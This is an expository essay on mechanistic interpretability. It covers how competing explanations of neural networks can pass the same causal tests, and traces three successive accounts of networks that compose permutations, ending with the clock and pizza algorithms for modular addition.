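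The information about *b*+*c* was available in the activations, but the map, rather than the network, had to compute the sum. Sutter and colleagues describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because building such a map requires perfect information about the network and its hidden states. They prove that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

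In the first task, a network must decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning both matched or both unmatched. With linear maps, the variables of the expected algorithm were easy to find in the early layers of a small trained network and much harder to find in the third. With non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was close to perfect in all three layers, so the apparent evidence about where the network stored those variables disappeared. The most complex map even reached an IIA above 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

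The second task used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm picks the answer based on the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues got a perfect IIA on untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, although those models never learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only at around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer non-linear map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training.

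An untrained network violates the fifth assumption, so these results go beyond the theorem. However, one algorithm for the first task, which copies the first object and works out the answer from there, stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the maps were not powerful enough. Maps trained on one set of names also had low IIA when tested on sentences with different names. Testing on new inputs can therefore catch at least some of these false explanations, but only if the inputs differ in the right way, since the same maps had done well on unseen sentences that used familiar names.

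### Linear maps can mislead too

Researchers could address this by going back to linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as one would hope if the maps were tracking something real. But linear maps may miss some real variables, because there is good evidence that networks don't store everything linearly. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. If researchers allow any map, however, they can find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they offer no general rule for trading a map's accuracy against its complexity.

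*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that linear maps are not entirely safe either. It begins with a thought experiment about grammar. A language model normally writes "the key is" and "the keys are", so some direction in its activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The thought experiment adds one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but connects to nothing downstream. The model behaves exactly as before, and gender has no effect on its verbs.

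A linear map can still combine the gender neuron and the direction that controls the verb by picking out the diagonal between them. Changing "the man" to "the woman" changes the gender neuron, and therefore the value along this diagonal. If the experimenter copies that value from one run to the other, the activations move along the whole diagonal, and so also along the direction that controls the verb. "The man is" can then become "the man are". This makes it look as though the model uses gender to choose the verb, although the experimenter's map created the connection.

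Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They found such features in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations standard in distributed alignment search. Even without specially added idle neurons, real models contain directions that happen to separate inputs by some property but aren't involved in the behaviour under study. Failing the interventions therefore counts against a candidate algorithm, but a candidate that passes may still describe a pathway the network never uses.

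### Questions, explanations and errors

In the exclusive-or network, a full search turned up too many explanations, while in the Pythia models a powerful map made one explanation fit almost anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) provides a framework that covers both of these seemingly different problems. Its title comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to social emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons it made.

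In this framework, an interpretability study involves three choices:

- **The query distribution, μ.** A query is a question about the network with a definite answer, such as "What will it output if we swap in these activations?" The distribution specifies which queries count and how much weight each one gets.
- **The admissible explanations, E.** This is the hypothesis space.
- **The error measure, D.** This determines how wrong an answer is.

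Each explanation *e* in E gives an answer to every query. Its risk is its average error:

L(*e*) = average, over queries *q* drawn from μ, of D(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* gives to *q*)

Let L(*e*) be the risk of explanation *e*. If every interchange intervention has the same weight, and the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, then IIA = 1 − L(*e*), so an IIA of 0.87 is a risk of 0.13. The best explanation in E is the one with the lowest risk. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has that risk, ignoring differences between explanations that the researchers have decided don't matter. Whether there is a tie therefore depends on the researchers' choices as well as on the network.

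A small example from the same paper shows how the choice of queries matters. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two internal nodes, A and B. The output is 1 if either node is 1, so either path alone is enough to carry X to the output. The possible circuits contain A, B, both or neither. Running a circuit alone means setting the nodes outside it to 0.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
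|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who checks only the ordinary outputs in the first two columns will find three perfect circuits. The interventions in the last two columns rule out two of them, leaving only the circuit with both nodes.

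This pattern is general, at least when some explanation in E answers every query correctly. An explanation that is right about a list of queries is also right about any shorter list taken from it, so adding queries can remove perfect explanations but never add any. Adding hypotheses keeps every existing perfect explanation and may introduce new ones.

Both rules can fail if every explanation in E makes some mistakes. Extra queries can then create a tie by lowering the leader's average to its rival's, and a new hypothesis can break a tie by scoring higher than both old leaders. In practice IIA is often well below 1, so researchers can't rely on either rule without checking.

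People often suggest breaking ties by choosing the simplest explanation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) recommends the most concise explanation among those that are faithful to the network, where faithfulness is tested on individual components as well as outputs. The two-path network shows why we should test the components before comparing sizes. If we judged the circuits only by their ordinary outputs and then kept the smallest, A and B would still tie, and we would have discarded the only circuit that passes the intervention tests.

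### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends a control for methods that find explanations too easily. Researchers run the whole analysis on the trained network, then repeat it on many copies with the same architecture but random weights. If *B* is the number of random copies, and *k* of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + *k*) ÷ (*B* + 1)

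With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, just under 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this to probes, which are simple models trained to read some property off a network's activations. A probe on BERT, an early language model from Google, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. But it did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, probes on the real model outperformed those on the random copies only at the middle layers. The numbers that represent a word at the input already contain much of the information about its part of speech, and that information can survive passing through random layers.

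The third test was more encouraging. Probes on a Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The input representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the last few layers. The network had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would have suggested.

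The perfect scores on untrained Pythia models would fail this control. If all 100 random copies also reach an IIA of 100%, then *p* is 101/101, or 1. The control is therefore worth using whenever the alignment map is powerful. But it cannot distinguish between the two algorithms for exclusive-or, because it tests whether a method finds a better fit in the trained network than in random ones, and both algorithms fit the trained network perfectly. It also does not compare either algorithm with one that the researchers haven't considered.

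### What the ties leave open

Méloux and colleagues knew about their rival explanations because they had listed them. Their study proves that explanations within a known hypothesis space often pass the same tests equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. It could not show that the space was missing an equally good or better explanation, because a computer can only enumerate explanations of a kind that someone has already specified. Evidence that researchers overlook mechanisms has to come from elsewhere, such as published accounts that later work replaced.

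The theorem about non-linear maps covers every algorithm that meets its conditions, including those that nobody has written down. If we accept unrestricted maps, there are certainly unconceived alternatives that would score perfectly, but for the same bad reason as the stated algorithm. This is an argument against unrestricted maps. We can't use the theorem to estimate how many serious alternatives would remain under a sensible restriction.

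A perfect score is no evidence that the hypothesis space is complete, because the risk L(*e*) depends only on how one explanation's answers compare with the network's. Poor scores are more informative about completeness, because if every stated explanation leaves a large residual, researchers have a reason to look for another.

A perfect score somewhat constrains unknown rivals, because any explanation that answers the same queries perfectly must give the same answers as the accepted one. But a rival that places its variables on other neurons is tested by different interchange interventions, and results from the original interventions may be weak evidence of how it would do on the new ones.

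Researchers can also make an explanation look unique by leaving out its rivals. Suppose we consider only two circuits for the two-path network, the one with A and the one with neither node. The circuit with A is then the only one that fits the ordinary outputs perfectly, although three circuits did so earlier for the same network. It is also the wrong circuit, as setting B to 1 would show. Similarly, a study of exclusive-or that listed only one of the two algorithms would report no disagreement about what the network computes.

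No study can consider every explanation, and leaving some out may be justified if there is independent evidence that networks don't work in the excluded ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state the restriction, so that readers can treat the short list as an assumption, and to report all the explanations that tie instead of picking one. Both requests are sensible, but even a complete report of the tied explanations covers only those that the study could have returned.

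### Does the explanation need to be unique?

On a pragmatic view of explanation, it matters little that incompatible explanations pass the same causal tests. Engineers use explanations to predict what a network will do and to change it. If two explanations serve both purposes equally well, an engineer can use either without settling which is true. Méloux and colleagues raised this view themselves as a possible response to their results.

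The exclusive-or network has four inputs, and every surviving explanation gives the correct output for all of them. Any of these explanations therefore seems good enough for someone who only wants to predict the outputs.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends a strong version of this reply. An experimenter can use even an absurdly complicated alignment map to manipulate the network so that it behaves as the algorithm predicts. If explaining a system means knowing how to control it and what would happen under each intervention, then such a map explains the network. The paper accepts that the network implements the algorithm in this minimal sense, and questions what more anyone could demand when the aim is to explain one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time.

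The paper adds that researchers are almost never in that position. They see a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to predict what it will do in other cases. They may also want to predict how it will change with further training. The tasks they care about, such as summarising a document, have no complete list of inputs. For these purposes, an explanation needs to describe how the network itself handles new cases, and a map fitted to the old ones may not do this.

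The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a simple example. A network has two inputs and copies the first to its output, ignoring the second. If the two inputs are equal in all our data, the explanation that the output comes from the *second* input will make correct predictions. It will also pass tests that intervene on the step between input and output. Its predictions fail once the inputs differ. One commenter suggested restricting the explanation to cases where the inputs are equal. Its predictions would then be correct, but, as the author replied, it would still identify the wrong cause.

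The condition would also help only if researchers thought to add it. In the example, we can see that the inputs are always equal. But with a language model, two properties of the text might always occur together in the test data without anyone noticing, and researchers would then have no reason to add the condition.

There is some evidence that the right kind of explanation carries over to altered versions of a task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites work by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would perform on such versions. One example is the price comparison task from Wu and colleagues' study, with the prices in Turkish lira. The predictions helped in cases where other methods could fail. Success at this kind of prediction supports an explanation better than a high IIA on the original inputs does,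 and it doesn't require showing that the explanation is unique.

The pragmatic reply is therefore enough when the explanation is used on the kinds of input and intervention researchers have tested it on. It can also be enough in a new case if all the serious rivals predict the same result, since it won't matter which is true. But researchers can check this only for the rivals they know about.

Safety work often needs explanations that hold beyond the tested conditions. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If an experimenter changes some activations and the model refuses more often, this shows that the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not establish that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention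 will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the refusal). Two explanations of refusal might predict the same behaviour on every prompt in the test set but different behaviour on that jailbreak. If researchers have stated both explanations, they can look for a prompt on which the predictions differ before an attacker finds one.

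## What happened when three teams explained the same small network?

A computer produced the rival explanations of the exclusive-or network by listing every candidate of a given kind. Researchers working by hand can produce rivals too. In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied the same kind of small network on the same task and published three different accounts of how it works. Each team had good evidence for its account, and the third found structure that the first two had overlooked.

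The network's task is to combine two permutations. A permutation rearranges a row of objects, and doing one permutation after another always gives a single permutation. Mathematicians call this multiplication and write *xy* for "first *y*, then *x*". Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs, and the network has to output the result for each.

The network has one hidden layer, with 128 neurons in the first two studies. We can describe each neuron by three lists of 120 numbers. The neuron adds the number for *x* in its first list to the number for *y* in its second, and replaces a negative total with zero (called ReLU). It then multiplies the result by each number in its third list and adds the products to the scores of the 120 possible answers. The network outputs the answer with the highest total score. The three teams disagreed about what the numbers in these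 lists mean.

### Three objects and a triangle

A row of three objects is enough to show the ideas involved. It has six permutations: one leaves everything in place, three swap two objects, and two move all three objects in a cycle. The result of combining permutations can depend on their order. If we swap places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3, the object that started in place 1 ends up in place 3. If we do the swaps in the opposite order, it ends up in place 2.

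A subgroup is a set of permutations in which combining any two members gives another member. The two permutations that leave the object in place 3 where it is form a subgroup. If we follow each of them with a swap of places 1 and 3, we get the two permutations that take the object in place 3 to place 1. A set made this way is called a coset. The cosets of this subgroup sort the six permutations by where the object in place 3 ends up. With five objects, the permutations that take the object in place 5 to place 1 form a coset with 24 members.

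A matrix representation, ρ, assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations: ρ(*x*)ρ(*y*) = ρ(*xy*). For example, if the corners of an equilateral triangle are labelled 1, 2 and 3, every permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix can describe. The sign is a simpler representation, equal to +1 for a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. A representation is irreducible if it does not break up into smaller ones. For five objects, the counterpart of the triangle representation is the standard representation, which is irreducible and uses 4×4 matrices.

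### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works with these matrices, in three steps:

1. Convert *x* and *y* into the matrices ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(*xy*).
3. For each possible answer *z*, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*xy*)ρ(*z*⁻¹), where *z*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *z*.

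If *z* is the right answer, *z*⁻¹ undoes *xy*, so the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For the triangle, the right answer scores 2, the three answers that differ from it by a swap score 0, and the two that differ by a cycle score −1.

They examined one network in detail and offered four kinds of evidence:

- The output scores looked like the predicted traces. Traces from just two representations, the sign and the standard one, explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When the researchers replaced the scores with this approximation, the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by 70%.
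- The lists for *x* and *y* consisted almost entirely of entries from the same two representations, which accounted for 99.9% of their variation. In the output lists they accounted for about 94%.
- The hidden neurons fell into separate clusters, 7 for the sign and 119 for the standard representation, with 2 that never fired. The researchers could recover the matrices ρ(*xy*) from the neurons' activations almost exactly.
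- Deleting the parts that the algorithm needs ruined the network. Without the standard representation's ρ(*xy*), the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Deleting parts that the algorithm does not use left the loss unchanged or lowered it.

Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on seven groups, which are sets whose elements can be combined much as permutations can. Some of these networks were transformers, the type used in today's language models.

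The second step had the least support. Only 11.3% of the variation in the standard neurons came from ρ(*xy*), while about 77% came from ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*) separately. The researchers worked out how ReLU neurons could do the multiplication for the sign, which involves only +1s and −1s. For the 4×4 matrices, they showed that the product was present, but not how the neurons computed it.

### Following one object

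In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. When they plotted the numbers in a neuron's lists, they found that the 120 permutations shared only a few distinct values, and that permutations with the same value belonged to the same coset.

One of their examples is a neuron that checks whether *xy* moves the object in place 5 to place 1. First *y* moves the object from place 5 to an intermediate place, and then *x* moves it from there. It ends up in place 1 only if the intermediate place is the one whose object *x* moves to place 1.

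| Middle place | Number for *x*, if *x* takes the object there to place 1 | Number for *y*, if *y* takes the object in place 5 there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

Suppose *y* moves the object in place 5 to place 4, which gives 2. If *x* then moves the object in place 4 to place 1, it gives −2, and the numbers cancel. If *x* instead moves the object in place 2 to place 1, the total is 4 and the neuron fires. So when the neuron fires, the object from place 5 is not in place 1. An output of zero is less informative, because ReLU also turns negative totals into zero. Of the 25 combinations of the two numbers, 5 cancel, 10 make the neuron fire and 10 give a negative total. Neurons with the signs reversed fire in the negative cases. With neurons for all 25 pairs of starting and finishing places, the network can find the answer by elimination.

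Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six. They compared every neuron with every subgroup (156 for five objects and 1,455 for six). More than 99.2% of the neurons were at least somewhat concentrated on the cosets of a subgroup, and in most of them the values within a coset were almost identical. Deleting the few neurons with no such pattern did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 five-object networks. Accuracy in the other two fell to 99% and 98%.

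They then intervened on the same 128 networks to test what the coset account predicts:

- The two input lists record different kinds of coset, so exchanging them should do great damage. Mean accuracy fell from 99.99% to about 1%, roughly what guessing would achieve.
- Cancellation depends on the numbers for *x* and *y* having opposite signs. Reversing the signs in either list alone reduced accuracy to 0%, and reversing both left it at 100%.
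- The neurons only need to distinguish zero from non-zero totals, so the network should work at least as well if negative totals count as positive. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value kept accuracy at 100% and cut the loss by a factor of about five million.

They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account equally well. In the three-object case, for example, a candidate answer sends all three objects to the same places as the right answer if the two are identical, one object if they differ by a swap, and none if they differ by a cycle. Subtracting 1 from each of these counts gives 2, 0 and −1, which are the traces of the triangle's matrices. A network that counted shared cosets would therefore produce output scores that looked like traces without multiplying any matrices.

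Other findings supported the coset explanation more directly. The output lists of two neurons had an average correlation of 81.4% if the neurons concentrated on the same coset, but about zero if they concentrated on cosets of different but closely related subgroups, even though such neurons often use the same representation. The researchers also looked for stored matrices and matrix multiplication, and found neither except for the sign.

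### The vectors that both teams missed

By early 2024 this looked like a dispute between two hypotheses, and a further experiment might have settled it. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that neither account was complete. (This is a different Wu from the one who led the price-comparison study.)

Wu and colleagues start from the fact that the triangle's matrices can rotate or reflect any arrow in the plane, but always rearrange the three arrows from the centre to the corners among themselves. They call a set of vectors that a representation permutes in this way a ρ-set. The standard representation of the permutations of four objects permutes the corners of a tetrahedron. For five objects, it permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space.

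The network builds a circuit from such a set, B, and one fixed direction *p*. The circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors *u* and *v* in B, or several neurons that together do the job of one. With five vectors, that makes 25 pairs. Apart from scaling, the three lists of the neuron for *u* and *v* are:

- for the input *x*: *u* · ρ(*x*)*p*
- for the input *y*: −*p* · ρ(*y*)*v*
- for the possible answer *z*: −*u* · ρ(*z*)*v*

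The dot product of two vectors, written with a dot, measures how far they point the same way. Adding up the neurons gives the score of each answer:

score(*z*) = −Σ (*u* · ρ(*z*)*v*) × ReLU(*u* · ρ(*x*)*p* − *p* · ρ(*y*)*v*), summed over all *u* and *v* in B

The matrices only shuffle the vectors in B, and the sum runs over every pair, so we can relabel the vectors without changing the total. This moves *x* and *y* out of the second factor:

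score(*z*) = −Σ (*u* · ρ(*x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹)*v*) × ReLU(*p* · *u* − *p* · *v*)

If *z* is the right answer, *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹ is the permutation that does nothing, and the first factor is *u* · *v*, which is largest when *u* and *v* are the same vector. The second factor is zero in exactly these cases, which removes the heavy penalty that the minus sign would otherwise produce. If *z* is a wrong answer, the permutation moves some of the vectors, and at least part of the penalty applies.

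We can check this with the triangle. If each corner arrow has length 1, its dot product is 1 with itself and −½ with each of the other two. If we choose *p* so that its dot products with the three corner arrows are 1, 0 and −1, the right answer scores 2, two of the wrong answers score 0.5, and the other three score −1.

Both earlier observations follow from the formulas for the lists. Each list is a combination of the entries of one representation's matrices, which is the pattern Chughtai and colleagues found. The number for *x* also depends only on which vector in B the permutation *x* carries to *u*. With five vectors, the number has only five possible values, each shared by 24 permutations, and these sets of 24 are cosets. The neuron in the table fits the formula exactly when *u* and *v* are the vectors for places 1 and 5, and the five vectors in the circuit have dot products of 4, 2,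 0, −2 and −4 with *p*.

For a single input list, the new description is equivalent to the two old ones combined. Wu and colleagues prove that a list with both earlier patterns must come from a ρ-set. Their account adds how a neuron's input lists constrain its output list, and how the neurons fit together. The coset account required the right pairs of numbers to cancel, but many sets of numbers meet that condition, including some that leave other totals so close to zero that the network would perform badly. It also explained little about the output numbers and left out the networks' bias, a constant added to each answer's score.

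The new account also explains why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another representation by 4×4 matrices, a pattern Chughtai and colleagues had noticed without finding the reason. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other one, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them.

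### The same results without cosets

The interventions on the 128 networks had come out as the coset account predicted. Wu and colleagues asked whether they would have come out differently if that account were false. They trained 128 networks to add numbers modulo 53, which means going back to 0 after 52, as a clock goes back after 12. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups other than the whole group and the one containing only zero. The coset account therefore cannot apply, but the interventions had much the same effects:

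| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations of five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two input lists | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of the *x* list | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of the *y* list | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
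| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The addition networks had less training and started with a higher loss, so the sizes of the effects are not strictly comparable. But the directions all agree, including the fall in loss when the absolute value replaces ReLU.

That last effect, which had looked like a distinctive success for cosets, has a simple explanation. For any total *t*, ReLU(*t*) equals *t*/2 plus |*t*|/2. In the ρ-set circuit, the *t*/2 terms cancel across the neurons, so switching from ReLU to the absolute value roughly doubles the useful signal. If the network is already right, this raises the probability it gives to the correct answer and lowers its loss.

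The control shows that these results do not require cosets, but the two kinds of network may still have something coset-like in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes neurons in addition networks that respond to "approximate cosets", which do not require a true subgroup. A broader version of the coset account might cover both columns of the table, but nobody had stated one at the time of the first interventions.

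### Turning an explanation into a proof

If those interventions cannot distinguish the accounts, researchers need another way to compare them. Wu and colleagues used compact proofs. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy without running the network on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had applied the method to small transformers that pick the largest number in a list.

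A program called a verifier receives the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a percentage that must never exceed the network's true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. Two trivial verifiers ignore the explanation. One always returns 0%, which is safe but useless (a "vacuous" bound). The other runs the network on all 14,400 pairs, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. A good explanation should allow a verifier to return a bound close to the true accuracy in less time than running every pair. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

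The verifier works in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find a lower limit on how far the right answer's score exceeds every other score in the idealised network.
3. Find an upper limit on how much the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that lead.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

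Suppose the right answer leads by at least 10 points in the idealised network. If the differences could reduce that lead by at most 6 points, the real network must also get this pair right. If they could reduce it by 12, the verifier cannot count the pair, even though the real network may answer it correctly.

With the ρ-set account, the second step takes very little computation. In the relabelled formula, the inputs and the answer appear only in the combination *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, so the right answer has the same lead for every pair of inputs, and the verifier needs to run the idealised network only once. The coset account also reduces computation, because one permutation can represent its whole coset. But wherever that account does not specify something, the verifier has to assume the worst case.

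Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on five objects and compared three verifiers:

| Verifier | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set account, the 55 networks it fits | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The mean was 50.4% because the verifier guaranteed almost perfect accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for most of the others. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that 45 networks did not fit the ρ-set account. Some did not use the same direction *p* in all the neurons of a circuit, and others lacked neurons for some of the pairs of vectors.

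The 91.7% figure leaves out 45 networks that fail conditions built into the verifier. Those networks must have had bounds of about zero, since the other 55 alone contribute 50.4 percentage points to the average over all 100. It is fairer to say that the third account came with a strong guarantee for about half of the networks. But all 100 networks showed both of the earlier patterns, so the 45 that the third account does not explain would have passed the checks behind the first two. The researchers found these exceptions by trying and failing to prove a strong guarantee for them.

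The threefold gain in speed should grow with the size of the group. For a fixed number of neurons, the time to check every pair rises with the cube of the number of permutations, while the time for the ρ-set proof rises only with the square. Nobody yet knows whether the method can work for large networks.

Wu and colleagues regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation but a vacuous bound, such as the coset account's 0%, as only weak evidence against it. Someone has to translate an informal explanation into a verifier, and the translation may rest on pessimistic assumptions that a better one would avoid. The 0% shows that this translation of the coset account left too much unspecified to guarantee anything. The coset pattern itself is real, since the ρ-set account implies it.

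A tight bound guarantees the network's accuracy and shows that the idealised network's scores stay close enough to the real ones to support that guarantee. But it does not rule out a better description, which might give an equally tight bound in less time or also cover the other 45 networks.

### What the theory of 2026 confirms

All three teams inspected networks after training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead proves that training, from almost any random starting point, makes each neuron settle on a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror-image partner, if it has one). It also proves that the matrices describing the neuron's three lists reduce to the simplest possible form, each built from two vectors, and that the matrix for the output list is proportional to the product of the other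 two.

The first result supports the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues reported, and the second matches relations that Wu and colleagues had found by measurement. The proof concerns a simplified setting in which neurons square their totals instead of applying ReLU and training uses every pair. It also relies on an approximation that holds while all the scores are small. Because the proof treats each neuron separately, it does not establish that the vectors in different neurons belong to one small ρ-set, or that the network has a neuron for every pair.

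*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) credits the ρ-set account with unifying the other two, and calls its main claim "essentially" equivalent to the simple two-vector form in the paper's own construction. This slightly overstates the equivalence. Any vector belongs to some set that the representation permutes, but for most vectors in the five-object case that set has 120 members. The coset pattern then disappears, because no two permutations need to share a value. The two-vector form alone does not explain why the networks use sets as small as five.

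Theorists also give different accounts of which representations networks prefer. He and colleagues found that wide networks learned larger representations more often, and suggest that these have an advantage at random initialization. Marchetti and colleagues predict that networks learn smaller representations first, an effect that is slight when a network combines two elements and stronger for longer sequences. Both can be true, because the first result concerns how many neurons adopt each representation, the second concerns the order in which a network learns them, and the two teams start training differently. Neither team offers Wu and colleagues' explanation, which was based on the number of neurons a circuit needs.

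Researchers are still using the task. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) adopts Stander and colleagues' model and training setup and adds three tasks built from the same multiplication rule.

### What each hypothesis space lacked

Chughtai and colleagues extended an algorithm that others had found in networks for modular addition. They measured how much of each neuron's activity came from the entries of a representation's matrices. That measure gives the same result whichever combination of entries a neuron uses, so they could identify the representation from it but not the pattern in the combinations, which contained the ρ-sets. The researchers had the mathematical vocabulary to describe the ρ-sets, but their hypothesis space did not include that description.

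Stander and colleagues searched more thoroughly, trying every subgroup, so they could not have overlooked the right one. But their measure depended only on whether a neuron's numbers were constant within each coset, not on what the numbers were. Changing 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to five other values would not have affected a neuron's score. Even an exhaustive search over subgroups therefore could not reveal that neurons in the same circuit share one direction *p*.

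The ρ-set account was therefore an unconceived alternative to both earlier accounts, although neither had been accepted for long or by many people. A better experiment could have favoured one of them over the other without leading anyone to the third. Wu and colleagues had the advantage of starting with both sets of observations. They also drew on an analysis of modular addition to guess how a neuron's output list relates to its input lists.

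Their own hypothesis space was incomplete too, because they assumed a shared direction and a full set of pairs. Forty-five networks lack at least one of these, yet they answer correctly and show both of the earlier patterns. None of the three accounts fits them. For the networks with missing pairs, they speculate that the neurons approximate the full sum, much as networks for modular addition approximate an integral. For the networks without a shared direction, they noticed that the directions all lie in a single plane, but they do not know how these networks work.

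## Have enough accepted mechanisms been displaced to expect more?

One small network with three published explanations could be a fluke. Stanford based his conclusion about science on repeated failures to conceive of serious alternatives, and a similar argument about interpretability would need repeated failures too. A relevant case is a published, experimentally supported account of a mechanism that later work replaced or redescribed. Besides the permutation networks, the clearest cases come from networks that do modular arithmetic and from one that plays Othello.

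### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and described its method in three steps:

1. Turn each number into an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and store the cosine and sine of that angle. With *p* numbers in all, the angle for *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and the whole number *k* is the frequency.
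2. Find the cosine and sine of *w*(*a*+*b*) with identities such as cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is highest when *c* is right.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues showed that these five terms explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They considered the algorithm fully reverse-engineered, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents their analysis as a case study.

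In the second step, the network must multiply numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*. Nanda and colleagues located this step "in the attention and MLP layers", where the MLP is the block of ReLU neurons that follows attention. Their description left open how the multiplication is divided between the two.

### The pizza

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the "clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza* and asked whether networks always learn it. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to treat both numbers alike, so it could not multiply them. Both learned the task perfectly.

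Zhong and colleagues worked out how the second kind might do it. Suppose we place the numbers 0 to 11 on a clock face and mark the midpoint between *a* and *b*. The pairs (2, 4), (1, 5) and (7, 11) all add up to 6 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Pairs with a different total have their midpoints on a different line. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in, hence the name "pizza". The score for *c* becomes

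|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is zero for numbers opposite each other, such as 0 and 6 or 1 and 7, so the network cannot distinguish a total of 6 from a total of 8. Several frequencies together make up for this. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of the answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

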